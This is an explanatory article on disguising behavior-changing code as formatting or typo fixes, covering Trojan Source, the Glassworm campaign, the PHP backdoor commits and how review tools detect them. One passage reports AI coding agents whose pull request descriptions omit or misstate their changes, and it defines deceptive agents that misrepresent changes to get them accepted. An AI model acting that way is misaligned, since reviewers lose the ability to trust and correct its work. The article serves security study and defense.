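# Can behavior-changing code be disguised as formatting, documentation or dependency updates?

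## What a code change is, and what it means to leave behavior the same

Software projects grow through many small changes, and in most organized projects someone other than the author checks a change before it becomes part of the program, a practice called code review. Reviewers tend to look quickly at changes that reindent a file, correct a sentence in the documentation or move a library to its next version. Some companies, including Meta, approve some of their changes automatically, without human review. The risk is that code that alters what the program does is presented as one of these harmless changes, either by mistake or to get it past review.

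Assessing that risk requires some terms from version control, the software that records a project's history. It also requires a careful definition of what it means for a program to behave as it did before, which is the harder part.

### From commit to release package

Most projects keep their history in a version control system called Git. That history is made up of commits, and Git's glossary, *gitglossary(7)*, describes a commit as a single point in the history of the project. A commit is a snapshot of every file at one moment and does not contain the change itself. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that a commit holds a pointer to a listing of all the files, pointers to the commit or commits before it, the name and email address of an author and of a committer, and a message. Git keeps two names because one person may write a change and another may apply it.

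A reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes. Git computes the diff on request from two snapshots. It compares their file listings, skips every file and folder whose fingerprint is the same in both, and compares the remaining files line by line. Some of what the diff shows is a guess. For example, Git keeps no record of renamed files, so it infers a rename when a deleted file and a new file have enough lines in common, by default more than half. It skips that check when too many files have been added and deleted at once. The diff also depends on which snapshots are compared. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the same two branches can show different diffs on two of the site's pages, because the pages use different starting points for the comparison.

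GitHub hosts Git repositories for a large share of the world's software. Authors there normally submit a change as a pull request, which others can review before it is merged into the project. The pull request page shows the author's description, the commits, the results of automated checks and the diff. Open-source projects often let anyone copy the repository and propose changes from the copy, while small teams and companies tend to give each member write access to one shared repository. Reviewers then comment, approve or ask for changes. GitHub's *Reviewing changes in pull requests* notes that administrators can require approval before merging.

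The automated checks usually include tests and a build. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The build turns source code into something a computer can run. It often pulls in dependencies, which are outside code that the project downloads and uses, usually by name and version number. The final product is the release package, the archive or binary that users install. A reviewer who reads the diff doesn't see the dependencies' code or the package, and the package can differ from the public repository.

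### Declared type, location and effect

A code change has three properties that are easy to confuse. Its declared type is what the author says it is, for example "fix typo" or "update dependency". Its location is the set of files and folders it touches. Its effect is how it changes the behavior of the program, the build or the tools that read the repository. Anyone can see the declared type and location in seconds, but the effect, which is what users care about, may take real work to determine.

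*Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) describes a harmless example from its study of Rope, a tool for refactoring Python code, which means reorganizing it without meaning to change what it does. The example comes from TextBlob, a language-processing library with a special list type called WordList. When a program appends a string to a WordList, the list first converts the string into a Word object. WordList's extend method adds several items by appending them one at a time, so it converts strings too. The researchers asked Rope to "inline" this method, a standard refactoring that copies a method's body into the places that call it and then deletes the method. Rope deleted the method without warning but left the call to extend in place. WordList inherits from Python's built-in list type, which has its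 own extend method, so the call now went to the built-in version, which converts nothing. The program still ran without an error, but its list now held plain strings instead of Words.

This change was labeled a refactoring, which by definition preserves behavior, but it altered behavior even though nobody lied about it. It deleted a few lines from one class in one file, and its location and diff would look the same if the refactoring had worked.

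A change's declared type and location do give some information about whether it alters behavior. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system refactored code. When given a general request to improve maintainability, the system made mostly cosmetic edits, which usually preserved behavior. Variable renaming made up 41–57% of the refactorings. Deeper restructuring broke behavior more often. So "renamed a variable" is decent evidence that the program does what it did before, and "refactored" is weaker evidence. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of Microsoft developers in which 77% of respondents said that refactoring frequently introduces subtle bugs and regressions.

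Git also does not check the declared type against the content. The commit message is free text, so a message that reads "fix typo" can accompany any change. The author field is not much more reliable. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* points out that Git lets users set the author and committer themselves, which makes it hard for others to know who really made a commit. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reported that in March 2021 two "Fix typo" commits carrying a backdoor reached the PHP language's repository under the names of maintainers who had not written them. The location is harder to falsify, since Git computes it from the snapshots, but it shows only where the change sits. The effect of a change depends on which programs read the changed file and what they do with it.

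### What counts as the same behavior

A code change preserves behavior if, for every input, the program produces the same output before and after the change. This is William Opdyke's classic definition for refactoring, and *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the starting point for a survey of the field. Opdyke also listed seven properties to check before refactoring, such as distinct class names and compatible signatures when one method overrides another.

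A change that makes no difference to most uses of a method can still fail to preserve behavior, because the definition covers every input. Ayub and colleagues give an example from an Apache library, where a method named getTokenList used to copy its data into a new list and return the copy. A refactoring shortened it to one line that returns a fixed-size view of the original data. A caller that only reads the list sees no difference, but one that tries to add an item gets an error, and one that overwrites an item silently changes the library's internal data.

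"The same thing" is just as hard to define, because it depends on what counts as observable. Opdyke's definition mentions only inputs and outputs, while Oliveira and colleagues also include exceptions, externally visible state, and timing or synchronization. If a function starts taking ten seconds instead of one to return the right answer, its behavior has changed only under the wider definition, but the delay would cause a failure in a web server that gives up after five seconds. The same problem arises with build output. Adding a comment to a source file doesn't change what the program calculates, but it moves every later line down, and line numbers can end up in the debugging information that a compiler writes into its output.

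Working programmers disagree about this too. Developers of LLVM, a large collection of compiler tools, mark some commits "NFC", for "no functional change". In a June 2021 discussion, David Blaikie proposed that a patch is not NFC if anyone could write a test that would need modifying once the patch goes in. Amini (2021), in *"NFC" Abuse*, said he used the same test, and applied the tag even to changes to programming interfaces if they met it. Another developer in the same thread, archived as LLVM's *"NFC" Abuse*, counted any modification of an externally visible function as a functional change, including adding a parameter or deleting an unused function. The thread also mentions the tag "NFCI", where the "I" stands for "intended". One contributor took it to mean that the author was not completely sure, but observed that many people put it on patches that obviously made no functional change.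 An "NFC" tag on an LLVM commit therefore reflects its author's belief that the commit makes no functional change, under a definition that other developers may not share.

Careful outside judges also have trouble telling whether a change preserves behavior. Ayub and colleagues had three people independently label 183 commits from seven open-source Java projects as preserving or changing behavior. The three had to meet to resolve 41 ambiguous cases, some of which required writing tests. Fifteen of these commits added something without touching the program's existing logic, for instance by making a private method public. The team counted every such addition as a change in behavior because a library's users might call the newly exposed method and misuse it. That rule is defensible, but another team could have chosen the opposite rule and produced different totals.

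### Why no program can settle the question in general

Even if a project settles on a definition, no tool can compare any old program with any new one and always report correctly whether they behave the same. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. It states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. "Contains the word *if*" is a property of the text, and a computer can check it easily. "Returns the square of its input" is a property of behavior, and so is "behaves like this other program".

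The argument for equivalence is short. It starts from the halting problem, the question whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm answers this question correctly in all cases. Now take any program A and any input i, and write two small programs:

- P takes a number n and returns n × n.
- Q takes a number n, runs A on i, throws away the result, and then returns n × n.

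If A finishes on i, then P and Q return the same answer for every n. If A runs forever on i, then Q never returns an answer, so the two programs differ on every n. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether A finishes on i, which Turing proved no program can do for every A and i. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a construction of this type to show that no model, however capable, can perfectly judge whether two programs differ.

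The same paper states that its proof assumes programs can run for any length of time. If every run had a time limit and the set of inputs were finite, one could in principle test every input. But even a function that takes just two 64-bit integers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is too many to test in practice.

The theorem rules out only a single method that is right about every pair of programs. It is still possible to prove that a particular pair behaves the same, or to build a tool that sometimes returns "don't know". The tool's designer can choose which way it errs. For deciding how much review a change needs, the useful tool never certifies that behavior is unchanged when it has changed, even if it often fails to certify changes that do preserve behavior.

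### Checks that settle some cases

Tools of that cautious kind are in daily use. Some compare syntax trees. Before translating or running a program, a compiler or interpreter turns its source text into a syntax tree, which records which operation applies to what. The tree leaves out most spacing and line breaks. If two versions of a file produce the same tree, they are the same program in that language and differ only in layout. After Black, a widely used Python formatter, rewrites a file, it checks that the new text produces a tree "effectively equivalent" to the old one. The check slows the formatter down, and users can turn it off.

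A second family of methods compares compiled output. The Linux kernel patch *scripts* (Cooper, 2014) adds a tool for this named objdiff. Cooper was cleaning up two cryptographic drivers for inclusion in the kernel, and some commits changed more than 90% of the lines, too many for any reviewer to be confident about the diff. Objdiff translates the machine code from before and after a commit into readable instructions, removes the memory addresses, and compares what remains. If nothing differs, the cleanup did not alter the code that the machine will run.

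LLVM applies the idea automatically when it tests BOLT, one of its tools for optimizing compiled programs. *Check llvm-bolt binaries before running NFC checks* (Amir, 2022) added a step that compares the BOLT binaries from before and after a patch, and skips further checks for functional change if they are identical bit for bit. A 2025 LLVM commit shows that the project still used the old and new binaries to tell whether a patch affected BOLT.

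Comparing compiled output can sometimes show that a change leaves behavior the same when comparing syntax trees cannot. For example, renaming a local variable in a C program changes the syntax tree, because the tree contains the name, but normally leaves the machine instructions unchanged.

Both can also fail to clear an innocent change. Boyd addressed one such case in *scripts*, a later patch to objdiff. When the kernel is configured to include debugging information, a shift in line numbers alone makes the compiled files differ, so he had the script strip that information before comparing. This makes the tool more useful, but it means deciding that line numbers do not count as behavior. A match also covers only what was compared. Identical output from one compiler, with one set of options and for one type of processor, gives no guarantee about code that the build includes only under other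 options, or about files that are never compiled.

If a reliable test gives different results on the old and new versions of the code, the behavior has changed. If every test gives the same result on both, the versions are known to match only on the inputs tested. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes that test suites cover a finite part of a possibly infinite range of inputs, so passing them doesn't show that two programs are equivalent.

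Ayub and colleagues' tool, SemaDiff, gives an idea of the size of this shortfall. For each commit, it looks for unchanged code that calls the changed code, and has a language model write a small additional class that also calls it. The model then writes tests aimed at the edit, and the tool runs them on both versions. If the results differ, it marks the commit as changing behavior. The team labeled 95 of the 183 commits as changing behavior. SemaDiff caught 53 of them and raised no false alarms on the 88 that didn't change behavior. It missed the other 42 because the tests found no difference or the tool failed to run. Even tests written specifically to expose an edit can therefore miss a large share of real changes. Existing tests would probably do worse, since in half of the cases no code in the project called the changed part. The commits were a deliberately hard set that mixed refactoring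 with other edits, so the results don't measure how often ordinary refactorings change behavior.

Language models can also judge a diff without running the code. In the same study GPT-5, since superseded, classified 86% of the commits correctly from the diff, compared with 76% for SemaDiff. But between 15% and 19% of the commits flagged by the three models tested this way were harmless. Oliveira and colleagues gave a smaller model 217 transformations made by Rope. After experts inspected what it flagged, they reported 13 distinct bugs, 12 of which the developers accepted. They describe the method as an aid to tests and static analysis. Its main limitation, they say, is that the model saw only the diff, so it may miss an effect that depends on callers, subclasses or imports elsewhere in the project. Human reviewers who read only the diff have the same problem. In the WordList case the diff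 shows the deleted lines, but a reader has to remember that Python's own list type has a method called extend.

### Who stands behind a misleading label

Much of the published evidence on mismatched labels concerns people who meant no harm. Developers often put several changes into one commit and, as Ayub and colleagues note, mention only the main one, so the message is true but incomplete. Any rule that relies on declared types must allow for a steady amount of this honest mislabeling.

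Coding agents, AI systems that edit code and submit changes with little step-by-step direction, also mislabel their work. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found 406, or 1.7%, whose descriptions matched the code poorly. The figure is rough because it comes from a score that compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code, the file types mentioned with those changed, and the wording with the type of task. When two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand, they found that the score caught 55% of the clear mismatches and that 26% of the pull requests it flagged were flagged wrongly.

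The team also sorted 432 partial or complete mismatches by type. In 45.4%, the most common type, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, which matters more here because an omission could let an unannounced effect through. Such omissions were the most common type among refactoring pull requests, at 40.5%. Reviewers or maintainers accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Some of these errors may arise because an agent's label reflects the request more than the result. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that when users repeatedly asked agents to refactor, the agents mostly made ordinary edits and sometimes undid their own earlier work.

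What can stop deliberate disguise depends on who is attempting it. Where anyone may propose changes, an outside attacker can open a pull request, write its description and choose which files to touch, but someone with authority in the project still has to accept it.

An attacker who hijacks a trusted contributor's account avoids part of that obstacle, because the change arrives with the contributor's access and reputation. Forging an author name gives an attacker less, since it takes only a setting in Git and gives no right to add anything to the project's repository. Cryptographic signatures help against forged names. GitHub marks a commit "Verified" if its signature checks out, and users can choose to have their unsigned commits marked "Unverified". A valid signature shows that the signer had the right key, but it gives no information about what the code does, and an attacker who stole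 the key along with the account can also produce one.

A trusted insider does not need stolen credentials, because their name, account and signature are genuine. They may also have the right to approve other people's changes. Identity checks correctly confirm who the insider is, but they cannot reveal a disguised change. Reviewers can find it only by examining the change itself, and they may look less closely because they have good reason to trust its author.

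A deceptive agent is a coding agent that misrepresents what its change does in order to get it accepted. It is much like the insider, since the project's own developers set it to work and gave it access. It may be hard to tell from outside whether an agent is deceptive or just careless. Gong and colleagues measured how far descriptions departed from the code, but a change missing from the description looks the same in the diff whether the agent lost track of it or left it out on purpose.

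## Formatting changes and text that looks different from what runs

A formatting change alters the layout of source text, such as its spacing and line breaks, and leaves the syntax tree intact. Developers often use "formatting" or "cleanup" more loosely, to include renaming a variable or reordering functions. Those edits change the tree, so they are refactorings, even if the program behaves the same. A reviewer has to take more on trust with a refactoring, because no program can check in every case that behavior is unchanged. A computer can check in moments that the tree is unchanged, which makes formatting a good candidate for light review. Meta counts it as a safe category when it sorts changes by risk.

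It is still easy to mislabel a change as formatting. In some languages, changing only the spaces can change the syntax tree. Reviewers also judge code as it appears on a screen, which can differ from the characters the compiler reads.

### When spaces change the result

This Python function adds up a list of numbers:

```python
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result + n
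    return result
```

Given 3, 4 and 5, it goes through the loop three times. The running total grows from 0 to 3, then 7, then 12, the loop ends, and the function returns 12. Now suppose someone moves the last line four spaces to the right:

```python
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result + n
        return result
```

In Python, indentation decides which lines belong to a loop. The return line is now inside the loop, so the function adds 3 to 0, then stops and returns 3 on the first pass. In the syntax tree, the return statement has moved from beside the loop to inside it.

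The diff for this change shows one line removed and one line added, both containing the same two words. Git also has an option to hide spacing differences, which helps when someone has reindented a large file, but it hides this change too. A test might also miss the change, because both versions give the same answer for a list with a single number. For an empty list, the old version returns 0 and the new one returns None, Python's value for "nothing".

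Languages such as C, Java and JavaScript mark the start and end of a loop with braces. The same shift in C looks like this:

```c
int total(int numbers[], int count) {
    int result = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++) {
        result = result + numbers[i];
    }
        return result;
}
```

The compiler ignores the extra spaces and builds the same tree as before, so the function still returns 12. But a reader who goes by the indentation may think the return line belongs to the loop. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a work on detecting tampered compilers, mentions two more misleading layouts: text that looks like a comment but isn't one, and text so far to the right that some editors don't show it. It recommends running a "pretty printer" (an automatic formatter) over the source before anyone reviews it. The formatter lays the code out according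 to its structure, so the layout can no longer contradict that structure. This works well for C but doesn't help with the Python return line, because a Python formatter has to keep indentation that carries meaning.

### What a syntax-tree check proves

After formatting a file, Black compares its syntax tree with the original's, and this check would detect the difference between the two Python functions above. If the check fails, Black stops with an error instead of saving the result.

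Black's style guide lists three cases in which the trees may differ. Black may add or remove optional parentheses in a statement that deletes something, which doesn't affect how the statement runs. It may move comments that state a variable's type, which newer versions of Python record in the tree. It also trims and reindents docstrings, the descriptive texts at the start of functions. A running program can read its own docstrings, so under a strict definition this changes behavior. Black's developers allow it because every real use of docstrings they know of cleans up that spacing anyway.

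The check can also have bugs. According to Black's *Change Log*, version 24.3.0 of March 2024 fixed one that let the formatter make incorrect changes to certain unusual strings with embedded expressions. Later in 2024, Black's developers blocked it from running on Python 3.12.5 because a memory fault in that release could make the safety check fail. A 2026 version warns users when their code targets a newer Python than the one running Black, since the check can't parse the newer syntax. These faults are narrow, and Black's developers published and fixed them, but a project that accepts formatting changes without close review should at least keep its formatter up to date.

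More importantly, the check shows only that one run of Black left one file's syntax tree unchanged. It doesn't cover edits the author made by hand before or after that run, and writing "ran Black" in a pull request doesn't prove that anyone ran it. To avoid relying on the author, a project can run the same version of the formatter with the same settings on the old file, then compare the output with the submitted file. If the two are identical, the change contains only the formatter's edits.

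Comparing the old and new syntax trees directly is more flexible because it also clears layout edits made by hand. However, most syntax trees leave out comments, so a change to a comment would pass. Neither comparison checks whether the original code was safe, so a backdoor in the old version would remain in the formatted one.

### Trojan Source

*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) showed that the code an editor or web page displays to a reviewer can be made to differ from the code a parser reads in the same file. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, announced the problem on November 1, 2021, and presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023.

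The problem comes from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems. A file stores its characters in logical order, roughly the order in which a person would read them aloud. English runs from left to right and Hebrew and Arabic from right to left, so Unicode has rules for displaying lines that mix them. It also has invisible control characters that let a writer override those rules. Editors and browsers follow these control characters when they display text, but compilers generally process the text in logical order.

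Most programming languages reject stray control characters in code but accept almost anything inside comments and quoted strings. Boucher and Anderson found that control characters in those places could change how the neighboring code appeared on the screen, and that it could still look valid. In their C example, the reader sees a condition that lets only administrators continue. The compiler treats that condition as part of a comment and skips it, so the program greets every user as an administrator. In other examples, a command appeared to be part of a comment but ran.

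Light Blue Touchpaper's original announcement, *Trojan Source*, listed eight affected languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The conference paper added SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. For each of the twelve, Boucher and Anderson wrote a small program that printed a message even though its displayed source suggested it would print nothing. Solidity's compiler was the only one that already had a defense, and it blocked only some of the control characters. The pair got the same results with a Chinese and an Israeli text standard, which suggests that any system that can mix writing directions has this weakness.

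They also tried look-alike letters. The Latin H and a Cyrillic letter look the same in most fonts but have different Unicode numbers, so a program can contain two functions whose names look identical. This worked in ten of the twelve languages, although GCC, a widely used C and C++ compiler, rejected the code, and Rust's compiler already warned about confusable letters.

Each method has its own entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. CVE-2021-42574 covers reordered text and CVE-2021-42694 covers look-alike letters. MITRE issued both entries in October 2021 and recorded them as vulnerabilities in the Unicode specification. The Unicode Consortium did not accept this description. The first entry, reproduced in Enginsight's *CVE-2021-42574*, includes the consortium's statement that the issue arises from the nature of international text and can affect applications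 that support Unicode. *RHSB-2021-007 Trojan source attacks (CVE-2021-42574,CVE-2021-42694)* (2021), from the Linux company Red Hat, rates both as moderate and states that they are not flaws in Red Hat's products.

The disclosure also raised the question of whose problem this was. Starting on July 25, 2021, Boucher and Anderson privately contacted nineteen companies and organizations and set a 99-day embargo to allow time for fixes. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a patch. Several dismissed the report at first because it didn't resemble a familiar type of vulnerability. In September the researchers turned to CERT/CC, a US-sponsored center that coordinates disclosures. It accepted the case the same day and brought in three more vendors.

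The paper and a CERT/CC note, Yarbrough (2021), in *Compilers permit Unicode control and homoglyph characters*, record how the main tools responded:

| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Version 1.56.1 reports an error when it finds the direction controls in source code |
| GCC | New warning, on by default |
| LLVM | New checks in a separate code-checking tool, but no compiler warning, because of the cost in speed |
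| Java | No change; the team called it an issue for code editors |
| Node.js (runs JavaScript) | No check at run time; recommends scanning the code beforehand |
| Visual Studio Code | Shows direction controls and possible look-alike letters by default |
| Emacs | Highlights suspected misuse of the controls |
| GitHub | Warning banner, with the controls made visible |
| Bitbucket | Makes the controls visible |
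| GitLab | Makes the controls and possible look-alike letters visible |

The Node.js developers gave the most detailed case against a check in the language tools. They argued that the JavaScript standard requires support for these characters, which have legitimate uses. A JavaScript program may also load a source file while it is running, when blocking the file would break a working service, and repeating the scan on every run wastes time. Boucher and Anderson prefer protection in the compiler because it covers everyone by default, including people who never review the code they use. As a precedent, they point out that most C compilers already warn about a notoriously unsafe input function.

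In code review, how code is displayed matters more than how the compiler reads it, because a reviewer decides before anything reaches users. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a banner on any file that contains such text. The banner advises readers to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters and check that they belong there. GitHub leaves the decision to the reader, and people who use the characters on purpose may ignore the banner. Altfield, who published an automated check for pull requests, observed that the banner doesn't flag look-alike letters.

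### Glassworm

Boucher and Anderson tested their method only on their own code. Since 2025, criminals have used a related trick in other people's repositories. The firm Koi Security named the malware Glassworm in October 2025, and the campaign goes by the same name. Much of the public information about its invisible characters comes from Aikido, which sells malware detection.

Aikido first saw the technique in March 2025, in malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. In October it appeared in extensions on Open VSX, a marketplace for code editor add-ons, and by the end of that month in GitHub repositories. According to Makari's *The Return of the Invisible Threat*, Aikido learned of the GitHub cases after a developer noticed that several of his repositories had new commits under his name that he hadn't made. The edits looked like his own work and matched the projects'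 style. The visible oddity in the commit history was the committer's email address, "null".

The Glassworm commits hid a program as invisible characters between two quotation marks, so the string looked empty. A short piece of visible code next to it decoded the characters and ran the program, which then fetched more code that could steal passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency. A careful reader could see that the visible code was running the contents of an apparently empty string, which has no innocent purpose. In Trojan Source, by contrast, the whole attack can look like ordinary code.

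The largest reported wave of this kind came in March 2026. Makari (2026) reports in *Glassworm Is Back* that a GitHub search for the visible decoding code returned at least 151 repositories, apparently compromised between March 3 and March 9. The true number was higher, because many affected repositories had disappeared before the search. The compromised repositories included Reworm, a JavaScript project, and one belonging to Wasmer, which makes software for running programs across platforms. The same technique appeared in two npm packages and a Visual Studio Code extension.

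The attackers in this campaign disguised the hidden code by surrounding it with edits that Makari describes as documentation tweaks, version bumps, small refactors and bug fixes that suited each project. He offers two possible explanations for these edits. The attackers may have had an AI system write them, or they may have adapted earlier commits from the same projects and pushed them again. He adds that nobody could feasibly write more than 151 such changes by hand, but that fits both explanations equally well. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* mentioned only the first explanation, reporting that the attackers appeared to be using language models.

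OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* adds to Aikido's evidence that the campaign exists. Its team, working separately from Aikido, decoded samples from npm and GitHub and found the address of a cryptocurrency wallet that the malware checks for instructions. The same address appeared in other firms' reports on infected editor extensions and Python repositories, which is good evidence that one group was behind all of them. The team's total of more than 433 affected repositories, packages and extensions is less independent, since it largely adds up figures the firms had published.

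There is less evidence about who or what wrote the cover edits, but it leans toward reused commits. Sharma (2026), in *ForceMemo*, examined the Python wave for StepSecurity, another company that sells protection against such attacks. The attackers took the latest genuine commit in each repository, added their code and uploaded the result in place of the original. The message, the author's name and the author's date stayed the same. Only the committer's details revealed the change. In one repository, Git recorded an author date in April 2017 and a commit date in March 2026. Many of these commits also had "null" as the committer's email, the same mark that Aikido's first GitHub victim had noticed months earlier.

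So the group had a tool that rewrote existing commits, and was using it within days of the wave that Aikido reported. An edit copied from a project's own history would fit the project's style without AI. This evidence is indirect, because the Python wave used no invisible characters and Sharma was not studying the 151 repositories. Comparing each cover edit with the project's earlier commits would probably show whether it was copied, but neither Makari nor Sharma reports doing that. None of the published accounts shows that AI wrote the edits.

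It is also unclear whether the disguise fooled any reviewers. Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* describes attackers submitting what look like small fixes, which suggests that someone accepted them. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that in the Python wave, the group stole developers' GitHub credentials through infected editor extensions and then overwrote the main branch directly (a force-push). This creates no pull request, so no reviewer sees a diff. The first GitHub victim's account of commits appearing under his own name fits this pattern. A realistic cover edit may therefore have been meant more for people who glance at the project's history later than for a reviewer deciding whether to accept it.

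The group has stayed active. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, October 2026) describes two malicious color themes for Visual Studio Code. The themes belonged to a cluster of extensions linked to Glassworm, with thousands of installs.

### What a scan for hidden characters catches

A scanning program reads the stored characters, so it can find an invisible character as easily as the letter A. Deciding which characters to report is harder.

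Before publishing Trojan Source, Boucher and Anderson had GitHub search more than a billion commits for direction controls that were opened inside a comment or string and never closed. The search covered all the public source code commits that GitHub had taken in between January and mid-October 2021. It returned 7,444 commits, and 98.8% of the results were false alarms. Typical examples were badly formed strings in right-to-left languages, and control characters at the start of file paths, which the researchers suspect were inserted by developer tools. The remaining 1.2% included a test for a security tool and some deliberately obscured JavaScript, but no confirmed attack. The Rust project searched every package ever submitted to its registry and found no sign of the attack either.

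Although 98.8% of the scan's warnings were false alarms, it flagged fewer than one commit in 130,000. Most projects would almost never see a warning and could investigate each one. A project can also ban these controls from its source files. Developers who need one in their program's output can write it as an escape sequence, a visible code that stands for the character.

The invisible characters in Glassworm are harder to handle with a simple ban. Makari calls them Private Use Area characters, which are numbers that Unicode leaves free for private use. OpenSourceMalware calls them variation selectors, which is the correct Unicode term for the ranges that Aikido published. Variation selectors pick between different forms of the character before them, such as the color and plain versions of an emoji. A scanner set up to look for Private Use Area characters would miss them, while one that reported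 every variation selector would flag a great many emoji in documentation. A long unbroken run of them is much more suspicious. The entry *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, names Glassworm and similarly recommends looking for files that contain an abnormal density of invisible characters and then decode and run something.

The usefulness of GitHub's warnings depends heavily on which characters they cover. GitHub (2025) announced in May that its banner would also cover hidden Unicode text, noting that AI systems in particular may read such text differently from how it appears. But when Makari examined the infected repositories that October, neither GitHub's website nor Visual Studio Code showed any sign of a problem.

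A scan that runs only on pull requests, like Altfield's, misses code that an attacker pushes straight to the main branch. Boucher and Anderson suggest scanning before every build and stopping the build if the scan finds a banned character, which works however the code arrived.

Even a well-placed scan with a complete list finds only this kind of disguise. The Python wave of March 2026 stored its malicious code as long strings of ordinary letters and digits, with no invisible characters. *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported on a different and much larger campaign, PolinRider. OpenSourceMalware had noted in March that PolinRider's malicious code doesn't typically use hidden Unicode, so a character scan would probably miss most of it. The scan would also miss the misplaced return line in the Python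 function, which needs only four ordinary spaces.

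## Documentation edits, comments and typo fixes

A documentation change edits only text written for people to read, such as a README file (a project's introduction), a manual page or a comment in the source code. It does not change how the program, the build or the tools behave. A change labeled as documentation may actually be code. The Glassworm attackers did something close to this when they surrounded hidden code with documentation tweaks. An edit to real documentation can also change behavior if a compiler, a build tool or a coding agent acts on the text.

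The label "fix typo" is broader than "documentation" because it can also cover changes to code. Correcting the spelling of an error message changes the program's output, and a script that searches for the old spelling will no longer find the message.

### The PHP commits

The best-known false typo fixes are the two that reached the source code of PHP, a programming language for websites, in March 2021. Schneier (2021) pointed out in *Backdoor Added—But Found—in PHP* that about 79% of websites used PHP, so a backdoor in a released version could have affected a great many of them.

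On Sunday, March 28, a commit appeared in the main repository under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, the project's founder. It was titled "[skip-ci] Fix typo" and described as a fix for a minor typo. The message ended with a sign-off in Lerdorf's name, but anyone can type such a line.

The tag in brackets was an instruction for the project's test system to skip the commit. "CI" stands for continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each change. Many projects let authors skip it for documentation edits, which normally don't affect test results, so the tag suited the title. Skipping the tests probably made little difference, because PHP's tests were unlikely to include the unusual web request that activated the backdoor.

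The diff, which PHP.Watch reproduced, added eleven lines of C to a file that handles compression and removed nothing, whereas a real typo fix usually replaces text. The new lines checked each web request for a header with a slightly misspelled name. If the header contained a certain keyword, PHP would run any code that followed the keyword.

PHP.Watch observed that the backdoor "wasn't really trying to disguise itself". The keyword was the name of Zerodium, a company that bought software exploits, and a note in the code claimed that someone had sold the backdoor to Zerodium in 2017. Commenters on Schneier's post said a plain text search would have found the function call that ran the sender's code.

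Nikita Popov, one of PHP's main maintainers, soon noticed the commit and reverted it by adding a new commit that undid it. He also suspended Lerdorf's access, assuming that someone had taken over the account. Seven hours later the backdoor was back, this time under Popov's name. According to The Cyber Post, the attacker had reverted Popov's revert. Levi Morrison, another developer, then removed the code for good.

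No release contained the backdoor. Both commits were on the branch for a version due at the end of the year, according to PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net* (2021), so the developers had months to find them. They postponed two smaller releases by two weeks to examine the rest of the code.

The mismatch was obvious to any programmer who opened the diff, so the disguise could only have worked on a person or an automatic rule that relied on the title. PHP did not require review before a commit entered the repository, so the project depended on someone reading the diff afterward, which someone did within hours. This was a clumsy attempt on a closely watched project, so it doesn't show how often false titles go unnoticed elsewhere.

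### How the attacker got in

Nikita Popov's (2021) first explanation turned out to be wrong. He wrote in his announcement that everything pointed to a compromise of the project's Git server rather than of one person's account. He had good reason to think so, because the server's log of incoming changes had an entry for every neighboring commit but none for these two.

On April 6 Popov corrected this. The server also accepted changes over the web with a username and password, which he hadn't known, and recorded them in a different log. That log showed that the attacker had tried a few usernames for each maintainer and got in as soon as the username was right, which suggests that they already had the passwords. These may have leaked from the user database, which was on another server running very old software. The database stored passwords as unsalted MD5 hashes, an outdated format that PHP.Watch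 called trivial to crack. But Popov had no direct evidence of a leak and couldn't explain why someone with the database would need to guess usernames.

The earlier explanation still appears in CNCF's *Compromise of PHP's development team self-hosted Git server*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks. The entry describes the server as compromised and the attacker's way in as unknown. The difference affects which defenses would have helped. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would stop an attacker who has only a password, but one who controls the server may be able to bypass its login checks altogether.

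PHP immediately made GitHub its main repository and required two-factor authentication for everyone with write access. Several developers also wanted commits to carry cryptographic signatures. Lerdorf suggested requiring them for PHP's source code and leaving them optional for documentation and other repositories until people were more comfortable with signing. Another participant objected that one of those other repositories held the code for PHP's website, which everyone visits. He recalled that changes pushed there used to go live automatically, so a malicious edit could have reached the public without waiting for a release.

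Three years later, PHP still did not require GPG-signed commits to its source code. In *Requiring GPG Commit Signing*, Rethans (2024) asked the other developers whether it should, and one participant replied that he had thought it already did.

### Comments and documentation that tools act on

Popov and Morrison could reject the typo label after reading eleven lines. An edit that changes only comments or documentation is harder to judge, because the reader needs to know which tools use that text.

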